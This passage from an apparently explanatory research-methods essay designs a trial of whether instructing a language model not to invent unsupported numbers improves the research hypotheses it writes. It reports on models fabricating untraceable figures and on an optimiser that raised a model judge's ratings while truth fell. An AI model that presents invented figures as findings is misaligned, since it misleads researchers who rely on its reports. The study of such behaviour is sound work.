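An invented ratio that is too small might lead a team to abandon a study because it seems to need too many cases. Planning for a ratio of 1.05 would require about 13,200 cases, when only 945 are needed to detect the true effect.

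## A trial that would answer the question

In the missing experiment, researchers would tell a model not to put unsupported numbers in its hypotheses, then test those hypotheses on data. This is feasible, and most of its parts have been done before. A few dozen hypotheses per group could show whether the instruction removes invented numbers, but it could take more than a thousand to show whether it also leads to better hypotheses.

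### Six versions of the same request

The trial gives the same research questions to every arm (a group that receives one version of the treatment).

| Arm | Text added to the request |
|---|---|
| No instruction | None |
| Neutral instruction | "Read the question carefully and write your answer in clear, complete sentences." |
| Plain ban | "Do not give any number that you cannot trace to a source." |
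| Ban with placeholder | The plain ban, then "Where a number is missing, write [TBD: evidence needed]." |
| Labelled range | "Give any number that you cannot trace to a source as a range, labelled as your own 80% forecast." |
| Script deletion | None; a program deletes the numbers from the no-instruction output |

The neutral instruction is as long as the plain ban but has nothing to do with numbers. Comparing the two separates the effect of the ban's content from the effect of adding any extra sentence. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar control to study a reminder about false correlations. An unrelated reminder of similar length also changed the model's internal activity, but only the correlation reminder substantially increased activity linked to causal reasoning. The placeholder and range instructions are longer than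 the plain ban, so they need a longer neutral instruction.

Testing the plain ban and the placeholder separately would show which of them does the work, which Jha and colleagues' bundled rules could not.

The trial could use the prompt in *Before the Action* as the common request. That prompt calls for one falsifiable claim in a short paragraph, followed by a numbered research plan. But it also includes instructions not to speculate beyond the supplied material and to match the strength of a claim to the evidence. These instructions are mild versions of the treatment, so the trial should remove them from every arm.

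Every arm of the trial should have an optional line for notes, so that the answer format has room for whatever an instruction requests. Heading that line "expected effect" would invite numbers in every arm. In the closest precedent, *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) asked Claude and GPT models for claims about two complete tables of machine-learning results, so a program could check every claim exactly. One prompt asked for the model's probability that each claim was true, but the format had no field for it, and none of the 709 claims included one.

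### What deleting the numbers afterwards would reveal

Suppose the no-instruction output is the familiar "High serum X raises dementia risk, HR 1.47 (95% CI 1.21 to 1.79)". The script shortens it to "High serum X raises dementia risk". The idea is the same as in the no-instruction arm, but the numbers are gone, as they should be under the ban. This splits the ban's total effect into two parts:

ban − no instruction = (script deletion − no instruction) + (ban − script deletion)

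The first bracket is the effect of hiding the numbers, and the second is the effect of any other change the ban causes in the model's output, such as a different idea.

Suppose reviewers pick the most promising hypothesis from each set of ten, and later data support 30% of their picks in the no-instruction arm, 34% after script deletion and 35% under the ban. The script, which only hides the numbers from reviewers, would account for four of the five percentage points gained under the ban. Without the script-deletion arm, the team would credit the ban with all five.

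If every hypothesis goes to a data test without selection, the first bracket should be zero, because deleting a hazard ratio doesn't change the predicted direction. The arm therefore also checks the coding, since a difference would mean that the people coding the hypotheses had read the same claim differently with and without its number.

The team should set the script's rules in advance. The script should delete ratios, intervals, P values and percentages, so that "a 47% higher risk" becomes "a higher risk". It should keep digits in names such as p53 and in descriptions of the population, such as "adults over 65". A language model would produce smoother sentences than a script but might alter the ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) used a model to rewrite human and AI ideas in one style. Experts could then tell them apart only 50% of the time, but the paper warns that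 such rewriting could change the content.

### Three sets of questions

Some questions should be about fictitious markers like serum X. Any finding about them in the model's output is invented, so nobody has to search the literature to prove it.

Other questions should come with a short abstract containing a few relevant figures, so that the team knows which numbers are legitimate and can count how many the model still uses under each instruction. That count matters because Jha and colleagues' rules also reduced the number of supported figures.

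Only the questions for the data test need real markers and real outcomes. These questions should leave the model a choice. If a question names both the marker and the disease, the model can choose little more than the direction of the link, so an instruction can hardly change the idea. A request to link one of 300 blood markers to one of 20 diseases allows 12,000 claims, counting both directions.

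The trial should use an existing dataset that is new or private, so that no model has trained on it. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one research idea. Two arms of the size calculated below would have 2,748 hypotheses in total, and testing them at that rate would take more than 270,000 hours. With an existing dataset, the team can calculate every association in advance and look up the result for each hypothesis.

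Expert ratings are not a good substitute for data. In the same study, scores for AI-written ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas after researchers carried out the ideas. Ratings by models may be worse. Yang and Shi used an automatic optimiser to find a procedure that a model judge would rate highly for novelty and quality. The judge's ratings rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%.

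### Outcomes and blind coding

| Outcome | What to count | How to code it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported numbers | Figures presented as findings or calculations that nobody can trace, per hypothesis | Two people working separately |
| Legitimate numbers lost | Supplied figures, labelled forecasts and design thresholds missing, compared with the neutral instruction | A program for supplied figures, people for the rest |
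| Vague intensifiers gained | Words such as "strongly" or "significantly" with no evidence behind them | A fixed word list, then a person |
| Testability | Whether the hypothesis still names an exposure, an outcome, a direction and a population | Two people, after the script has removed numbers from every arm |
| Support in unseen data | Whether the data show the predicted effect under a rule fixed in advance | A program |

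A placeholder shows which arm a hypothesis came from, so the script should remove placeholders, labelled ranges and all other numbers before anyone judges direction and population. The people who count unsupported numbers have to see the original text, so full blinding is impossible for that outcome. Fictitious markers help because they leave less to the counters' judgment.

For real markers, coders should open the cited source and check that it reports the number for the same marker, outcome and population. A model can reach a correct conclusion without sound evidence. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, the model with the most correct conclusions (14) provided only one paper that supported its hypothesis. Another model reached 12 correct conclusions but provided no supporting papers. For supplied abstracts, a program can do most of the matching if each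 figure has an identifier, as measurements did in Park and colleagues' system.

Even unbiased coding errors make an effect harder to detect. Suppose the true share of hypotheses with unsupported numbers falls from 60% to 30%, and the coders catch 90% of these hypotheses but wrongly flag 5% of the others. They will record a fall from 56% to 30.5%. Detecting this smaller fall takes 56 hypotheses per arm, instead of the 40 needed without coding errors.

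For the data test, the team could use the labels of Stoffl and colleagues and compare the results with those for random pairs of markers and diseases. A prediction of no effect needs its own rule, because a rule that requires a significant result could never support it. The team could count such a prediction as supported if the confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter.

The share of hypotheses that a trial supports can differ from the share that are true. If a test has 80% power and a 5% two-sided threshold, it will support 80% of true directional claims and about 2.5% of claims where no effect exists. A rise in support from 30% to 35% would then mean the share of true claims had risen from about 35.5% to 41.9%.

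### When an invented number can affect the result

The plain ban is an instruction to use fewer numbers, so a drop in numbers shows little more than that the model followed it. A script that deletes numbers would score almost perfectly on this outcome without improving the ideas.

An ordinary data test has the opposite limitation, because it checks the direction of the effect and ignores the predicted ratio of 1.47. The ban could remove every invented ratio without changing the share of supported hypotheses, even if those ratios would have misled researchers. To detect that harm, the trial must let the number affect a decision or a score.

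Invented numbers could influence which hypotheses people choose. To test this, one group of reviewers would choose from hypotheses the model wrote without being told to avoid invented numbers, and a separate group would choose from the same hypotheses with the numbers deleted. Since the ideas are identical, a difference in how often the data support each group's choices would come from the numbers.

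An invented hazard ratio could also influence the size of the study. To test this, the team would check each hypothesis on a random part of the dataset containing the number of cases that its hazard ratio implies. By the earlier formula, a hypothesis with a ratio of 1.47 would get 212 cases. A hypothesis without a number would get 945, enough to detect a ratio of 1.20, the smallest effect of interest. The comparison would show how many real effects researchers miss when they rely on the invented ratios, and how many fewer cases they need.

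Researchers can also score each forecast itself. For an 80% range, a standard rule works on the log scale and adds the range's width to ten times the distance by which it misses the result. Lower scores are better. If the observed ratio is 1.20, a range from 1.1 to 1.8 scores 0.49, while a narrower range from 1.4 to 1.55 scores 1.64 because it misses the result. The rule discourages both absurdly wide ranges and falsely precise ones. The observed ratio should come from a large sample so that sampling error does not dominate the score.

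### How many hypotheses the trial needs

To compare two independent groups, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives this formula:

n per arm = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares in the two arms, and the constants again give 80% power. If the share of hypotheses with an unsupported number falls from 60% to 30%, then

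n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.30² ≈ 40

If the share supported by data rises from 30% to 35%, then

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.05² ≈ 1,374

The slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 42 and 1,377, so the figures are approximate.

The calculation treats the hypotheses in different arms as unrelated, but the arms answer the same questions. Some questions will produce supported hypotheses under almost any instruction, and comparing answers question by question removes that shared variation. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for this paired design. It subtracts a term that depends on ρ, the correlation between the two arms' results:

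questions = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Change to detect | Independent groups, hypotheses per arm | Paired, ρ = 0.5, shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported numbers fall from 60% to 30% | 40 | 20 |
| Unsupported numbers fall from 10% to 5% | 432 | 227 |
| Supported hypotheses rise from 30% to 40% | 354 | 177 |
| Supported hypotheses rise from 30% to 35% | 1,374 | 688 |

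These formulas are unreliable for samples as small as 20, so the team should use at least 40 questions even with pairing.

Kotawala warns against the shortcut of multiplying a standard calculator's per-group figure by 1 − ρ. According to the paper, this gives half the correct sample size with several calculators, including R's pwr package. But the sample-size guide got 170 per group from pwr in an example where Kotawala's account of the package implies about 85. Using the paired formula directly is safer.

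All the percentages in the table are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for generated hypotheses. A small pilot can't supply them reliably. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* used a pilot of 30 cases to plan a paired comparison of diagnostic accuracy, and calculated that it needed 156 cases to detect a difference of 18 percentage points. But in the pilot, one model alone was right in seven cases and the other alone in four, a difference of only 10 points, which would have taken more than 400 cases to detect.

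Testing all 15 pairs of the six arms would increase the chance of a false positive. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for every pairwise comparison, including any the user might prefer not to report. A simpler approach is to choose three main comparisons in advance, testing the plain ban, the ban with placeholder and the labelled range each against script deletion. Dividing the 5% threshold by three increases the number of shared questions needed from 688 to 917. Script deletion reuses existing output, so the models would write 4,585 hypotheses for the other five arms.

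### Several hypotheses from one question

Asking for five hypotheses per question is cheaper than finding five times as many questions, but hypotheses on one question tend to succeed or fail together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the benefit for yes-or-no results when the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling each question K times multiplies the variance of the average by

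(1 + 2/K) / 3

With K = 5, this is 0.47. So without pairing, 642 questions with five hypotheses each (3,210 hypotheses in total) give about the same precision as 1,374 questions with one each. Treating the 3,210 hypotheses as independent would make the reported standard error about a third too small. On real tests, Miller found correct standard errors up to three times as large as those that assumed independence.

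Lowering the temperature to get more consistent answers does not solve the problem. In Miller's example, setting the temperature to zero triples the part of the variance that repeated sampling can't remove. Lowering the temperature also means testing the model at a setting that users may not choose.

Models also repeat hypotheses across separate runs. Yang and Shi's best procedure produced 240 hypotheses, but only 93 were distinct. On their score for each run of ten hypotheses, the 90% interval for its advantage over a direct request was 1.30 to 2.25, but it widened to 0.38 to 3.30 when they allowed for the repeated claims. They also reran the direct request because the original runs were two days older. The new trial could avoid this time gap by running all its arms in random order over the same period.

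### Wordings, models and judges

A trial with one wording of the ban tests only that wording. The team should write several paraphrases of each instruction and assign them to questions at random.

Five wordings may be too few. Suppose the ban raises support by 5 points on average, but the effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points. With five wordings, that variation adds a standard error of 4/√5, or 1.8 points, to the average. This is as large as the trial's planned sampling error, and adding questions can't reduce it. Power would fall from 80% to about 50% with five wordings, and to about 70% with 20.

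Nobody knows how much the effect of a ban on invented numbers depends on its wording, and the evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to label texts for 2,361 social science hypotheses. Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion. Yet for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant effect in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. Wording may therefore matter little on average and still give a team many chances to find the result it wants. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025), the correlation between simulated and human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across defensible choices of model, settings and prompt. The team should register all these choices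 before the trial and report every combination it runs.

The trial should also test several current models from different companies and report each model's result separately. Testing more models shows whether the effect holds more widely, but it does not replace testing more questions.

Model judges can also change their verdicts when a prompt is reworded. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items under two equivalent wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, even after allowing for how often each judge's verdicts varied under the same wording. In a smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a different prompt reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

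The choice of judge can matter more than the prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models the correct answers and had them mark 600 responses as right or wrong. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but that overstates how well they did, because near-unanimous verdicts from the same judges set the standard for 553 of the responses. The share of a judge's errors that came from accepting a wrong response, rather than rejecting a right one, differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models. In this trial, a lenient judge might miss invented ratios, and a strict one might flag legitimate thresholds.

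Such differences can reverse a finding. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used three small models to judge the same medical answers. The judgments from two of these models led to opposite, statistically significant conclusions about whether patients who gave few details got more advice to see a doctor.

People can avoid much of this by coding the numbers themselves, since six arms of 40 hypotheses make only 240 texts. For the data test, a model may have to extract the direction and population from thousands of hypotheses, but people should check a random sample from every arm. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, using 100 human labels alone gave a false positive rate of about 10%, while combining human and model labels without correction gave 30% to 40%.

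### How to read the results

| Pattern | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Unsupported numbers fall equally under the ban and the neutral instruction | The extra text matters, and the ban's content adds nothing |
| Numbers fall only under the ban, and support matches script deletion | The ban changes the wording without measurably improving the ideas |
| Numbers fall, and support is higher than after script deletion | The ban changes the ideas, either for the better or towards safer claims |
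| Numbers fall, and support is lower than after script deletion | The ban leads the model to worse ideas, or to claims too vague to test |
| Numbers fall, but intensifiers rise | The model replaces invented figures with unfounded words |
| Unsupported and legitimate numbers both fall | The ban is too broad |
| The placeholder works much better than the plain ban | The model needs an acceptable alternative to a number |
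| Reviewers' picks do better after script deletion than with the numbers visible | Invented numbers mislead the people who choose what to study |
| About 80% of the labelled ranges contain the result, and they score better than a standard range for the field | The forecasts are worth keeping |
| Unsupported numbers do not fall under any instruction | The model ignores the instructions, so the trial can't show what compliance would do |

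"Matches" has to mean more than a nonsignificant difference. If the confidence interval for the change in support runs from −4 to +6 points, the ban could still have a useful or harmful effect. The team should decide in advance how small a difference it would ignore, and claim a match only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

The share of supported claims could also rise because the model has switched to textbook facts. Yang and Shi's score can help check for this. They asked other models how likely each possible claim was and corrected those probabilities against the true results. A claim's score is 1 if it is true or 0 if it is false, minus its corrected probability. A true claim with a probability of 90% scores 0.1, and one with a probability of 30% scores 0.7. A false claim with a probability of 30% scores −0.3. The score depends on which models supply the probabilities, so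 it should supplement the share of supported claims rather than replace it.

The team could run the trial in two stages. The first would use the fictitious markers and supplied abstracts, because people can code those answers in a few days. If none of the instructions reduced unsupported numbers in that stage, the team would have little reason to test hundreds more questions against the data.
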